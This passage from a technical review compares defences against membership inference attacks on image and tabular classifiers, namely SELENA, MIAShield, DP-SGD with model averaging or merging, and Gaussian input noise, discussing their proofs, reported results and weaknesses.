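| DP-SGD, $\varepsilon=4$ | 56.0% / 52.8% | 39.1% / 53.8% | not tested |

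Split-AI performs as the proof predicts when the attacker queries the exact record. Changing one feature or pixel raised attack success to 60.8%, 64.1% and 66.0% on the three datasets. The same change gave the attacker no advantage against the student model.

Split-AI's accuracy stays within 0.7 points of that from averaging all 25 models' predictions, but the student loses another 3 to 4 points. On Texas100 the student is still slightly more accurate than one undefended network, and with a different activation function it was 4.4 points better. Those undefended networks were badly overfitted, though, and averaging the 25 models gave 56.6%, which is higher than the accuracy of SELENA's student.

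DP-SGD resisted attack slightly better than SELENA but lost much more accuracy. The table's DP-SGD figures come only from attacks that query the record once, while its SELENA figures are the highest from any attack, including one designed for SELENA. The single-query attacks were right 53.3% and 54.8% of the time against SELENA on the two tabular datasets. In the attack designed for SELENA, the attacker trains their own Split-AI on the members they know, estimates the label that the target record would have received, and compares it with the student's output. This attack made the most difference on CIFAR-100, where it raised the success rate from 55.1% to 58.3%.

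Early stopping takes less computation than SELENA but loses more accuracy. When Tang and colleagues stopped training an undefended network early enough to make attacks as weak as they were against SELENA, its test accuracy was 8 to 13 points below SELENA's. Training on CIFAR-100 with one graphics processor took 29.6 hours for SELENA and 1.8 hours for the undefended network.

The owner can adjust $L$ much as they would a noise level. On Purchase100, raising $L$ from 5 to 15 lowered the student's accuracy from 79.8% to 77.3%, because each model had fewer records to learn from. It also lowered the success of single-query attacks from 55.7% to 51.6%.

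### How a similar record gives another away

All these figures are averages over many records. Aerni and colleagues found the records that SELENA protects worst by examining how one record affects another record's label.

In the example with five models, suppose A is a picture of a frog with the wrong label "truck", and B is a near-copy of it with the right label. To label B, SELENA uses models 2 and 3. Neither has trained on B, but both have trained on A, so they probably classify B as a truck. The student then learns to associate B with "truck". If A had not been in the data, models 2 and 3 would probably have classified B as a frog. An attacker who queries A can therefore look for an unexpectedly high probability of "truck".

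With $K=25$ and $L=10$, on average six of the ten models that label B were trained on A. The proof is still correct because it concerns Split-AI's answer about A, while the leak comes through its answer about B.

Aerni and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with LiRA, using mislabelled images as canaries.

| Images under attack | TPR at 0.1% FPR against SELENA |
|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 6.8% |
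| Mislabelled images | 13.8% |
| Mislabelled images, each with a correctly labelled copy that may also be a member | 52.7% |
| Mislabelled images, each with a copy that is always a member and has the same wrong label | 99.7% |

The third result is close to the maximum possible, because A's wrong label can leak through the copy only if the copy is also in the training data, which happens half the time. SELENA's test accuracy was about 93% throughout, compared with 94% to 94.5% for an undefended network. The undefended network leaked more, with a TPR of 13.4% on ordinary images and 100% on mislabelled ones.

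The result in the second row does not depend on deliberate copies, so Aerni and colleagues attacked Split-AI directly to check whether ordinary similar images were responsible. When they queried a mislabelled image itself, they did no better than guessing, which is consistent with the proof. When they queried the most similar image in the rest of the training data, they did much better, and about as well as against the finished student. This is strong evidence that the wrong labels leak through neighbouring images.

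Tang and colleagues had already acknowledged that nearly identical records with different labels would break the defence against attacks that use several queries, but they argued that such pairs are rare in real data. For each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-100, they found the closest test image with a different label, measuring distance by pixel differences. Only 6 training images had such a neighbour within a distance of 1, and attacks using neighbours more than 6 away were about as accurate as guessing.

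Aerni and colleagues replied with examples from CIFAR-10. They compared images using features from a large pre-trained network and found pairs such as a bird that closely resembles another bird labelled "airplane". Their measure seems more relevant than pixel values, since shifting a photograph by a few pixels can change most of those values but has little effect on how a classifier processes it. One such pair is also enough for judging how well SELENA protects the most exposed record.

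The 99.7% figure is less realistic. Aerni and colleagues found no near-identical pairs in which both images were mislabelled, and they note that this test resembles an attack in which someone plants copies in the training data.

Similar records may be more common in medicine. An owner who knows which scans come from the same patient could leave them all out of the training sets of the same $L$ models, much as a PATE owner can give them all to one teacher. In the example, B's label would then come from models trained on neither A nor B. This would not help with similar records that the owner fails to notice.

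PATE's noise would hide A's single vote whichever image the teachers were labelling. In SELENA, A influences 15 of the 25 models and, through them, potentially the label of every other record. SELENA removes A's influence from one label and puts no limit on the rest. (DP-SGD, even with too little noise for a useful guarantee, leaked less in the same study at about 91% accuracy.)

### MIAShield keeps the ensemble in service

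*MIAShield* (Jarin and Eshete, 2022) lets the ensemble answer queries directly, without a student model. The owner splits the data into disjoint parts and trains one model on each. Suppose model 1 trains on records A and B, model 2 on C and D, and model 3 on E and F. A component called the exclusion oracle compares each query with the training data. If the query is C, the oracle finds it in the second part, and only models 1 and 3 answer. If the query is a new record, all three answer. The user receives the class with the most votes and, in some settings, the average probability for that class.

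Even a perfect recogniser would leave a small difference between members and non-members, because the ensemble uses one fewer model for members. Split-AI avoids this by using $L$ models for both.

Jarin and Eshete tried five recognisers:

1. The simplest has no access to the training data and leaves out whichever model is most confident in the winning class.
2. An exact matcher compares a cryptographic hash of the query with the hashes of all training images. A hash is a short code computed from the file, and changing one pixel changes it completely.
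3. An approximate matcher uses perceptual hashes, which stay similar when two images look similar.
4. A classifier learns to predict which part of the data an image came from, using a compressed version of the image and the output of a model trained on all the data. If the classifier is not confident enough, it treats the image as a non-member.
5. A chain tries the exact matcher, then the approximate one, then the classifier.

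The first was clearly worse than the others, because the most confident model is often not the one that trained on the image. The approximate matcher did best overall.

The tests used AlexNet on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CH-MNIST, a set of 5,000 microscope images of colorectal cancer tissue. Attacks on the undefended network's probabilities reached an AUC of 0.71 on CIFAR-10 and 0.89 on CIFAR-100. MIAShield and DP-SGD both reduced this to about 0.5. Compared with the undefended network, MIAShield lost about 1 point of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2 on CH-MNIST, and gained about 1.5 on CIFAR-100. DP-SGD lost about 20 points on CIFAR-10, 14 on CH-MNIST and 25 on CIFAR-100.

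The gain on CIFAR-100 is again measured against a single undefended network, and it may not come from leaving models out. Jarin and Eshete trained the separate models on shifted, rotated and flipped copies of their images to make up for each having less training data, which raised each model's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by about 10 points, to between 35% and 38%. If the undefended network trained without such copies, the comparison favours MIAShield. DP-SGD was also a weak baseline in one respect, because at $\varepsilon=1{,}000$ on both CIFAR datasets it lost a great deal of accuracy without providing a useful formal guarantee.

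In *Ensemble Partitioning*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) also train models on separate parts of the data, but they combine the models with a master model and apply a uniform mapping that makes the confidence scores look alike. They report good protection against several attacks and high classification accuracy. Because the mapping acts on the confidence scores, label-only attacks and LiRA on canaries would be the most informative tests of it.

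### What the recogniser can leak

For each query, MIAShield has to determine whether the record is a member, which is what the attacker wants to know. Any visible effect of that decision, right or wrong, can leak membership.

The defence can leak membership when the recogniser misses a member. Suppose one of five models has memorised the frog with the label "truck". When the attacker queries the exact image, the ensemble uses only the other four models, and their average probability for "frog" is 0.9. The attacker then alters the image just enough for the recogniser to miss it. The ensemble now uses all five models, the fifth gives "frog" a probability of 0.05, and the average falls to 0.73. For a non-member, the ensemble uses the same five models both times, so the average should barely change. The drop therefore reveals the member, even though the predicted class is "frog" in every case.

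In the final, 2023 version of the paper, Jarin and Eshete tested an attack of this kind by adding noise to more and more pixels of an image and watching for jumps in the probabilities. They saw no pattern that separated members from non-members. But they used only ten randomly chosen members and ten non-members from each of the two CIFAR datasets, far too few to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Ordinary images also show the effect much less than mislabelled ones would.

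Jarin and Eshete also altered images in bulk, rotating them by up to 15 degrees, shifting them by up to five pixels, or adding noise to as many as 225 pixels. The classifiers made more mistakes as the changes grew, but attack AUC mostly stayed near 0.5, rising slightly with pixel noise, especially on CIFAR-100. They attribute the low AUC to these mistakes, which weaken the evidence available to the attacker. Honest users who submit altered photographs are also more likely to get wrong answers, which they list as a limitation.

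Response time can also reveal membership. The exact matcher can stop searching when it finds a member, but it has to search the whole list to rule out a non-member. Jarin and Eshete shuffled the list before each search and added random delays to queries about members. They then could not tell 5,000 members from 5,000 non-members by response time, because the times overlapped too much.

In their 2022 version, Jarin and Eshete acknowledged that they had done only limited tests of attacks on the recogniser. They suggested choosing a recogniser at random for each query to make the defence harder to deceive. Random choice would make individual attacks less reliable, but an attacker who can repeat a query could average over the choices.

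Similar records are a further problem that these tests did not address. If A and its near-copy B are in different parts of the data, a query about B should exclude B's model but still use the model that memorised A's wrong label. The attacker can then learn about A by querying B, much as with SELENA. A influences only one model in five, but MIAShield adds no noise to hide that influence.

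## Noisy gradients combined with averaged or merged models

DP-SGD limits each record's effect on the network's parameters at every training step, and therefore limits how much one record can affect the answers to other queries. SELENA and MIAShield place no such limit. The noise that DP-SGD adds lowers accuracy, and researchers have tried to recover some of the lost accuracy by averaging versions of a network from one training run or by merging several private networks.

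### How noise, batch size and training length set ε

For each record $i$ in a batch, training computes a gradient $g_i$, which shows how the error on that record changes with each of the network's parameters $\theta$. In DP-SGD, the owner draws a random batch of about $B$ of the $N$ training records and shortens any gradient longer than a clipping bound $C$ to length $C$. The owner then adds Gaussian noise to the sum of the gradients and takes a small step:

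$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i\in\text{batch}}g_i\min\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+\mathcal N(0,z^2C^2I)\right).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $z$ is the noise multiplier. One record can change the sum by at most $C$, and the noise scale is $zC$. If the attacker knows that a record would be in the batch, the step has a privacy loss of $\mu=C/(zC)=1/z$.

Usually the attacker doesn't know this, and their uncertainty adds protection. Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, give the standard rule. If a step is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private for the records in its batch, and each record has a chance $q$ of being in the batch, then the step is private for the whole dataset with

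$$\varepsilon'=\log\big(1+q(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\big),\qquad \delta'=q\delta.$$

With $\varepsilon=1$ and $q=0.01$, $\varepsilon'$ is about 0.017. For a long run of $T$ steps with plenty of noise, the total loss is roughly

$$\mu\approx\frac{B}{N}\cdot\frac{\sqrt T}{z}.$$

For example, training on 50,000 records for 10,000 steps, with batches of 1,000 and a noise multiplier of 2, gives a total privacy loss of $\mu\approx1$, or $\varepsilon\approx4.4$ at $\delta=10^{-5}$. Each record appears in about 200 steps, and if the attacker knew which ones, $\mu$ would be $\sqrt{200}/2\approx7$.

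The network's accuracy depends on the noise in the average gradient, which has scale $zC/B$. A larger batch reduces this noise but also raises $\mu$. If the number of passes through the data stays the same, doubling the batch halves the number of steps, so the owner needs only $\sqrt2$ times the noise multiplier to keep $\mu$ the same. The noise in the average gradient then falls by a factor of $\sqrt2$. DP-SGD works poorly on small datasets because large batches would include each record very often.

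### What the noise costs on CIFAR-10

The table's DP-SGD figures come from a 2022 study by De and colleagues, as Rao and colleagues report them. They are now mainly of historical interest, but many later papers still compare against them. The bound on TPR applies to the DP-SGD column. The last column shows Rao and colleagues' own method. All the networks were trained without public data, and an undefended network reaches about 94% accuracy.

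| $\varepsilon$ | Bound on TPR at 0.1% FPR | DP-SGD (2022) | Protecting images but not labels (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 56.4% | 83.0% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 65.9% | – |
| 4 | 5.5% | 73.5% | 88.2% |
| 6 | 40% | 78.8% | – |
| 8 | none | 81.4% | – |

The accuracies in the two columns were obtained under different guarantees. Rao and colleagues treat the labels as public, which suits a case where a registry already lists diagnoses but the scans are private. During training, they replace the network's output probabilities with a random draw from a distribution centred near them, and compute the error from that draw. The parameter update also uses the image's activations inside the network, and the draw adds no noise to those, so the guarantee for a published network depends on how the proof handles them. An accuracy at $\varepsilon=1$ that exceeds DP-SGD's at $\varepsilon=8$ is a good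 reason to test the method with canaries.

*When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (2026) provides a more direct comparison, using a method that trains only selected parameters. At three privacy levels, networks trained this way correctly classified 64% to 73% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 55% to 68% for the original DP-SGD. The figures for other methods come from papers with different networks and privacy accounting, so small differences mean little.

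### Averaging within one training run

The simplest way to combine noisy models is to keep a running average of the parameters while training continues:

$$\bar\theta_t=\beta\,\bar\theta_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,\theta_t.$$

Aerni and colleagues used $\beta=0.9999$, which averages over roughly the last 10,000 steps, and took the average as the finished network.

Averaging parameters over training steps helps late in training but can hurt slightly early on. Suppose that at each step a parameter moves a distance $d$ towards its best value, while noise shifts it randomly with standard deviation $s$. After $T$ steps it has moved $Td$, with accumulated noise of $s\sqrt T$. A plain average over those steps has moved only $Td/2$, with noise of about $s\sqrt{T/3}$, so its ratio of progress to noise is 13% lower. Once the parameter only fluctuates around its best value, there is no progress to lose, and averaging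 cancels much of the fluctuation.

The owner can also save checkpoints of the network at intervals and average either their parameters, which gives one network, or their outputs, which gives an ensemble. *Differentially Private Model Merging* (Yin, Zaheer and Li, 2026) describes two earlier studies of this. Shejwalkar and colleagues tried several ways of aggregating checkpoints in 2022, and Indri and colleagues found in 2023 that averaging them can improve performance and reduce its variance.

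Combining checkpoints does not weaken the privacy guarantee. The accounting for DP-SGD adds up the privacy loss from every noisy update and assumes the attacker sees them all. Such an attacker could already compute every checkpoint and any average of them. This is an example of post-processing invariance, which Das and Mishra (2024) explain in *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning*. No calculation on a differentially private result can weaken its guarantee unless the calculation uses the private data again. An owner who picks the best checkpoints by testing them on private records does use the data again, and has to include that step in the privacy accounting.

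The guarantee doesn't get stronger either. Suppose the owner averages an early and a late checkpoint and gives the late one a weight of $w$. The result is

$$\bar\theta=\theta_{\text{early}}+w\,\big(\theta_{\text{late}}-\theta_{\text{early}}\big),$$

which is the early checkpoint plus a scaled-down copy of the later updates. Scaling shrinks a record's effect and the noise by the same factor. As Yin and colleagues point out, the average therefore has only the guarantee of the later checkpoint.

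Averaging could still increase actual leakage within that guarantee. An attacker who sees only the finished network faces more uncertainty than the privacy accounting assumes, and averaging removes some of that uncertainty. Anyone testing such a defence should attack the averaged network, because the owner releases that one.

### Merging separately trained private models

Yin and colleagues study how a company that has several private models trained on the same data, each with a different $\varepsilon$, can produce a model with a privacy level that none of them has, without training again. They first prove that a merging rule needs information about how the company trained the models. A rule based only on the models' parameters can do little more than return the most private one.

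**Random selection** publishes model $i$ with probability $\pi_i$. For any chosen $\varepsilon$, let $\delta_i(\varepsilon)$ be the allowance for failure that model $i$ needs. Random selection then needs at most about the weighted average,

$$\delta(\varepsilon)\le\sum_i\pi_i\,\delta_i(\varepsilon).$$

The exact bound is the larger of two such averages, one for adding a record's influence and one for removing it. Suppose the target is $\varepsilon=4$ at $\delta=10^{-5}$, and the company has one model with $\mu=0.5$ and another with $\mu=1$. At $\varepsilon=4$, $\delta$ is practically zero for the first model and about $4.7\times10^{-5}$ for the second. The company can therefore publish the second model with probability up to 21%.

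The expected accuracy of random selection is the same weighted average of the models' accuracies, so it never exceeds the best input model's accuracy. The guarantee applies before the draw, so if the second model is drawn, the people in the data have only that model's protection.

In **linear combination**, the company publishes the weighted average of the models' parameters, $\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i$. If it knows only each model's privacy parameters, it has to assume the same privacy loss as for publishing all the models together. Yin and colleagues show that the loss can be this large, because the weighted sum reveals everything if each model stores its results in a different set of parameters.

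They derive a lower loss for independent runs of DP-SGD in which every step uses all the records. In the notation above, the loss of one step is

$$\mu_{\text{step}}=\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i\eta_i\,2C_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_i\eta_i z_iC_i)^2}}.$$

The factor of 2 appears because one record may be swapped for another, not just removed. For $k$ models with identical settings and equal weights in the average, the formula gives $\sqrt k$ times the privacy loss of one model, as in the simple case of noisy outputs.

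Their experiment on MNIST included models trained for 20 steps with noise multipliers of 32 and 64. Individually, these models have $\mu=0.28$ and $\mu=0.14$. If they use the same learning rate and clipping bound, averaging them with equal weights gives $\mu=0.25$, the same privacy loss as one model with a noise multiplier of about 36. In a linear problem, merging therefore saves the company a training run but doesn't improve the trade-off between privacy and accuracy.

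The lower figure may not hold for DP-SGD as people usually run it. Because the individual models stay hidden, they can differ between the datasets with and without the record, which can change every record's gradient. Yin and colleagues bound the whole difference by $2C$, which is correct if the owner clips the total gradient to length $C$. In their experiments, however, they clipped each record's gradient separately, and the sum over MNIST's 60,000 records can be much longer than $C$. The loss for publishing both models, $\mu=0.31$, is the safer figure.

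Linear combination always did better than random selection when estimating a mean, and usually did on MNIST too. On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues trained a network without noise on half of the images, then continued training it on the other half using DP-SGD with several settings, so the privacy guarantee covers only the second half. Some merged networks were more accurate than all of their input networks. Yin and colleagues show the accuracies only on graphs, so the size of the gain is unclear. Their baseline is the input networks, but a single network trained from scratch with the merged network's privacy loss would be a fairer comparison.

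The shared starting point probably matters a great deal. Two networks with different random initialisations can learn the same features in different positions, in which case averaging their parameters mixes unrelated values. Networks trained further from the same pre-trained model tend to keep their features in the same positions.

### Pooling models from several companies

In *Boosting Model Performance through Differentially Private Model Aggregation*, Collet, Dadashi and colleagues (2018) combined private models, each trained on data from one of 38 retailers that used the marketing service Bluecore. Each model was a logistic regression, which turned a weighted sum of 19 measures of browsing and buying into the probability that a customer would make a purchase in the next 15 days. In the better of their two methods, they added noise once, to the trained weights, and set $\varepsilon=0.01$.

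To help a new retailer, they ran its customers' data through all the private models and trained a second model, made of boosted decision trees, on the resulting predictions. This raised the AUC of the purchase predictions by an average of 9.72% over a logistic regression trained without noise on one month of the new retailer's own data. The increase is relative, so an AUC of 0.70 would become about 0.77.

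That baseline is weak because it had little data and couldn't use decision trees. The amount of data seems to matter less than expected, since the average gain was still 8.92% over a noiseless logistic regression with a full year of the retailer's data. Increasing the number of partners from 5 to 35 didn't change the average gain much either.

The decision trees may therefore explain a large part of the improvement. With Collet and colleagues' second method of adding noise, most of the individual private models were hardly better than guessing, yet pooling them still raised the AUC by 4.85%. Even a useless model returns some weighted sum of the customer's 19 measures, and dozens of different sums give the trees most of the information in the original measures. Collet and colleagues don't report a test with boosted trees on the retailer's own data, which would separate the two effects. The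 experiment also provides little evidence about neural networks, since both methods of adding noise need a problem with a single best solution.

### Protection without a useful guarantee

Aerni and colleagues tested how well DP-SGD works as an empirical defence when the noise is too small to give a meaningful privacy guarantee. They averaged the weights as described above and averaged each image's gradient over eight altered copies before clipping. They also replaced batch normalisation, because it mixes information between the records in a batch and so stops clipping from limiting each record's influence. The table shows their three versions for CIFAR-10, all with $C=1$. The last row gives the attacker's success on canaries.

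| | 88.3% accuracy | 91.1% accuracy | 91.8% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise multiplier $z$ | 0.2 | 0.00625 | 0.003125 |
| Batch size $B$ | 2,048 | 64 | 64 |
| Passes through the data | 200 | 16 | 25 |
| Noise in the average gradient, $zC/B$ | 0.000098 | 0.000098 | 0.000049 |
| $\varepsilon$ at $\delta=10^{-5}$ | about 3,600 | about 180 million | about 1.1 billion |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 2.7% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

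The first two versions have the same noise in the average gradient, but their values of $\varepsilon$ differ by a factor of about 50,000 because one record has much more influence in a batch of 64 than in a batch of 2,048. The canaries were more exposed in the second version, but only by a factor of 3.5. At this level, $\varepsilon$ is a poor guide to how well an attack on the finished network can work.

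Other empirical defences leaked much more under the same kind of test:

| Defence | Test accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR, ordinary images | TPR at 0.1% FPR, canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP (less confident training, randomised confidence scores) | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss (training that keeps the loss above a threshold) | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| Features learned without labels, SimCLR | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
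| Features learned without labels, MoCo | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| Student trained on synthetic images | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| DP-SGD, 88% version | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, 91% version | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| No defence | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100% |

SELENA and the student trained on synthetic images, the defences closest in accuracy to the 91% version, were slightly more accurate but leaked 5.5 and 7.6 times as much, respectively. The student would have looked safer than the 91% version in a test on ordinary images alone. Among the defences near 88% accuracy, HAMP leaked least, but still about ten times as much as DP-SGD.

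These results make low-noise DP-SGD a good default for an owner who would otherwise use no defence or a defence without a proof. The 91% version lowers accuracy by about three points. Low-noise DP-SGD is a much less convincing choice for sensitive data. If one candidate in ten is a member, an attacker who flags a canary at these rates is right 75% of the time against the 88% version and 91% of the time against the 91% version, though they can flag only a few of the members.

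The measured protection also depends on the attacker's access, which in these tests was limited to the finished network. An attacker who watches every update or plants records in the training data may do far better, and an $\varepsilon$ in the thousands gives no meaningful guarantee against such attacks. Aerni and colleagues did not test the defence without weight averaging, so their results don't show how much the averaging affected accuracy or leakage.

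The protection largely disappeared in a second version meant to reach 92% accuracy. Halving the noise multiplier and training for 25 passes instead of 16 added less than one point of accuracy, while the share of canaries that the attacker could identify rose from 9.5% to 63.2%. SELENA was more accurate and less exposed than this second version. The clipping bound and batch size were the same in both versions, so clipping alone cannot explain the earlier protection.

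### A genomics exercise with two levels of noise

*Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (Bertoli, 2026) reports the results of a 2025 attack exercise by the US standards agency NIST, which tested a second series of noise levels. In federated learning, several clients each train a model on their own data and send it to a server, which averages the models. The task was to predict a soybean's seed-coat colour from 125,767 gene variants. Four clients trained networks without noise, with $\varepsilon=200$ and with $\varepsilon=10$.

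The attacker was the server, working with one dishonest client. It saw each client's network before averaging, so averaging did not protect the clients from it. For each of 73 records, the attacker had to name the client that had trained on it or say that none had. Bertoli used another model to combine seven attack models and the loss, so ensembling here helped the attacker.

Bertoli also ran a membership test on the dishonest client's 116 records, 13 of which were members, and compared the combined attack with a simplified LiRA without shadow models. The accuracies in the last row come from a separate simulation with different training lengths.

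| | No noise | $\varepsilon=200$ | $\varepsilon=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records assigned correctly (guessing gives about 26%) | 53% | 38% | 25% |
| Members found at 1% FPR, combined attack | 6 of 13 | 4 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Members found at 1% FPR, simplified LiRA | 12 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Accuracy of the jointly trained network | about 93% | 80–85% | 16–47% |

An $\varepsilon$ of 200 gives no useful privacy guarantee, yet the attacks became weaker, in line with the results on CIFAR-10. At that level, the simplified LiRA found no members, while the combined attack still found four. With only 13 members, this is weak evidence that the combined attack is better, but it shows the danger of declaring a defence safe after one attack fails.

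At $\varepsilon=10$ the attacks failed, but the network also predicted poorly. Some of the simulated networks were less accurate than guessing among the four colours, which would be right about 25% of the time. The small number of records probably explains much of the poor accuracy, since the noise in the average gradient grows as the batch shrinks. Soybean genome data are also an extreme case, with vastly more variables than records.

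The networks without noise also used a different optimiser and a different form of normalisation, so part of the drop between the first two columns may come from those changes rather than from the noise.

### Why rare cases require memorisation

Aerni and colleagues suspect that no defence can combine very high accuracy on CIFAR-10 with good protection for the most exposed images unless it uses public data. They draw on a 2020 argument by Vitaly Feldman. Many datasets have a long tail, in which a large share of cases belong to rare types, each with only one or two examples in the training data. For example, the training data may contain only one picture of a boat on land, labelled "ship". A network that memorises this label will later classify some similar pictures correctly, while a network that does not learn it will misclassify them.

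The single picture might also be mislabelled, such as a person labelled "truck", and memorising it would then be useless. The network cannot tell from one example whether the label is correct. Feldman proves that, when the tail is heavy enough, a classifier has to memorise some training labels to reach the best possible accuracy.

The definition of differential privacy shows the conflict. Suppose that a network trained without the picture of the boat would have a 10% probability of correctly labelling a new picture of a boat on land. With $\varepsilon=1$, including the picture can raise this to at most $e\times10\%$, or 27% (ignoring $\delta$). Das and Mishra state that the limit for a group of $k$ records is $k\varepsilon$, so two pictures of boats on land could raise the probability to at most 74%, and three to at most about 96%. (With three, the limit comes from the probability of a wrong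 label, which can fall from 90% to no less than $e^{-3}\times90\%$, or about 4.5%.) Private training can learn patterns that several records share, but it can learn very little from a record whose pattern no other record shares.

The same reasoning applies to defences without a proof. If including one record raises the chance of a correct answer from 10% to 90%, an attacker can guess "member" whenever the answer is correct. This attack uses only the predicted class, and for that record it has a TPR of 90% at an FPR of 10%. Neither adding noise to the confidence scores nor averaging more networks can prevent this as long as the predicted class remains as accurate.

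*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) supports part of the argument with theory and experiments in which DP-SGD did more damage on long-tailed data, even within a single class. However, Feldman's theorem doesn't quantify how much of the accuracy on a particular dataset depends on memorisation. One defence failed near 92%, which is consistent with a limit there but doesn't establish one, and Aerni and colleagues leave a formal statement as an open question.

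Learning without labels doesn't clearly avoid the problem. The SimCLR and MoCo networks gave mislabelled canaries their wrong label only 1.3% of the time, so they hardly memorised any labels. But they did memorise unusual images, and an attacker with access to the part of the network that computes features could identify 41% to 65% of those.

Pre-training on public data can avoid the conflict, because a network already trained on many images of boats on land doesn't need the private one. This would fit with Jebreel and colleagues' pre-trained network, which was more accurate and less exposed than the one without pre-training. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) also describes pre-training on randomly generated images, which removes the need for a public dataset. A network can learn general features like edges and textures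 from such images, but presumably not what a rare type of boat looks like.

The public data also have to resemble the private data. In one experiment in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, a network was pre-trained on upright CIFAR-10 images and then trained privately on rotated ones. Its accuracy fell from 91% to 37% as the rotation increased. A hospital whose rare cases appear in no public collection would have the same difficulty, and a network is also most likely to memorise those patients' records.

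## Noise added to training inputs, and whether it helps classification

Engineers used noise in training to improve accuracy long before anyone used it for privacy. If the owner adds fresh random noise to an image each time the network trains on it, the network never trains on the same input twice, which makes the image harder to memorise. This could improve predictions on new images and make members harder to recognise. Unlike the gradient noise in DP-SGD, input noise usually has no proof of privacy. In the main experiment on CIFAR-10, the noise level that helped accuracy was well below the levels that weakened attacks.

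### Why noisy inputs act as a penalty

Suppose that a network returns a single number $f(x)$ for an input $x$ with label $y$, and that its error is $\tfrac12(f(x)-y)^2$. The owner adds independent Gaussian noise $\eta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input value. If $\sigma$ is small, the output changes by roughly the noise times the slope, so the expected error is

$$\mathbb E\left[\tfrac12\big(f(x+\eta)-y\big)^2\right]\approx\tfrac12\big(f(x)-y\big)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2.$$

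The last term penalises steep slopes. To memorise an unusual record, a network usually has to change its output sharply near that record, so adding noise discourages memorising. A network that memorises less has a smaller generalisation gap, which weakens many attacks.

The approximation treats $f$ as linear over the range of the noise. It also leaves out a curvature term, which is small when the network already fits the label. In an invented example with one input, a network has memorised a record with label 1 by returning 1 within 0.1 of it and 0 everywhere else. The slope at the record is zero, so the formula gives no penalty. That is correct for $\sigma=0.01$, because the noisy input almost never leaves the memorised region. But with $\sigma=0.1$ it leaves 32% of the time, and the expected error is 0.16.

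The network can avoid this error by widening the region if no other training record is close by. Input noise may therefore do little to protect isolated records, which include some of the most exposed. None of the input-noise studies described here reports a canary test that would settle this.

### Gaussian masking on CIFAR-10

Kolomyaki, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking*, multiply each input value by $1+\kappa Z$, where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian draw. The noise on a value $x_j$ then has standard deviation $\kappa|x_j|$, and the penalty becomes

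$$\frac{\kappa^2}{2}\sum_j\left(x_j\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\right)^2.$$

They prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Noise rounds off the corner at zero. If a unit's input averages $z$ and has noise $s$, its expected output is

$$z\,\Phi(z/s)+s\,\varphi(z/s),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The proof keeps the first term and treats the second as an error. At $z=3s$ the second term adds only about 0.15%, but at $z=0$ it is the whole output. In one simulation the shortened formula matched the true average up to about $\kappa=0.2$.

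They also prove that, with small noise and an extremely wide network, the training error falls quickly towards a floor that rises with $\kappa$. A simulation with 500 artificial records showed the same pattern. This floor helps privacy because the network cannot fit its training records perfectly.

The attack experiments split CIFAR-10 into four sets of 10,520 images, to train and test one target network and one shadow model. They used a fully connected network with 100 hidden units and a small convolutional network (the usual type for images). The attacker trained a simple classifier on the three highest probabilities from the shadow model. The table gives the attack AUC after 120 passes through the data. The accuracies come from a different fully connected network, with 4,096 hidden units.

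| $\kappa$ | Input values that change sign | Attack AUC | Test accuracy of the larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.782 | baseline |
| 0.2 | practically none | – | above the baseline |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.692 | lower than at 0.2 |
| 1.2 | 20% | 0.585 | lower than at 0.5 |
| 1.8 | 29% | 0.543 | 49.9% |

Kolomyaki and colleagues give only the last accuracy as a number and show the others on a graph. Accuracy improved at $\kappa=0.2$, but the reported AUCs begin at $\kappa=0.5, by which point accuracy was already falling, so these results do not support a claim that noise improves both privacy and accuracy. At $\kappa=1.8$, more than a quarter of the input values change sign, so the small-noise formula no longer applies.

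Noise at $\kappa=0.2$ improved accuracy even though the larger network already used dropout, cropping, flipping and softened labels. But fully connected networks are weak image classifiers. A convolutional network with dropout stayed at about 71% accuracy at $\kappa=0.2$ and lost accuracy with more noise. In a separate MNIST test, a server averaged the parameters of five workers that had trained on noisy images, and accuracy still fell as $\kappa$ rose.

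The undefended target in the attack experiments had hardly any protection against overfitting, and training it for less time also made the attack less successful. After 20 passes, the attack's AUC was 0.578, slightly lower than the 0.585 for the network trained with noise at $\kappa=1.2$ for 120 passes. Without the accuracies of those two networks, it is impossible to tell whether noise did better than early stopping.

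In an appendix, Kolomyaki and colleagues measure accuracy and leakage on the same convolutional networks, for $\kappa$ up to 1.2, and compare the noise with DP-SGD. They present the results only as graphs. They report that the gap between the methods narrowed on the better network, which suggests that DP-SGD had the advantage on the simpler one.

The attack was also weak. It used neither LiRA nor the record's label, so it could not detect that a network had learned to classify a particular person as a "truck". Input noise doesn't hide such a record from the training procedure, because the network trains on a fresh noisy copy in every pass, and averaging 120 copies reduces noise of $\kappa=1.8$ to about 0.16. Any protection has to come from the network's failure to fit the record, and the study includes no formal privacy accounting.

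### Overfitted and well-regularised baselines

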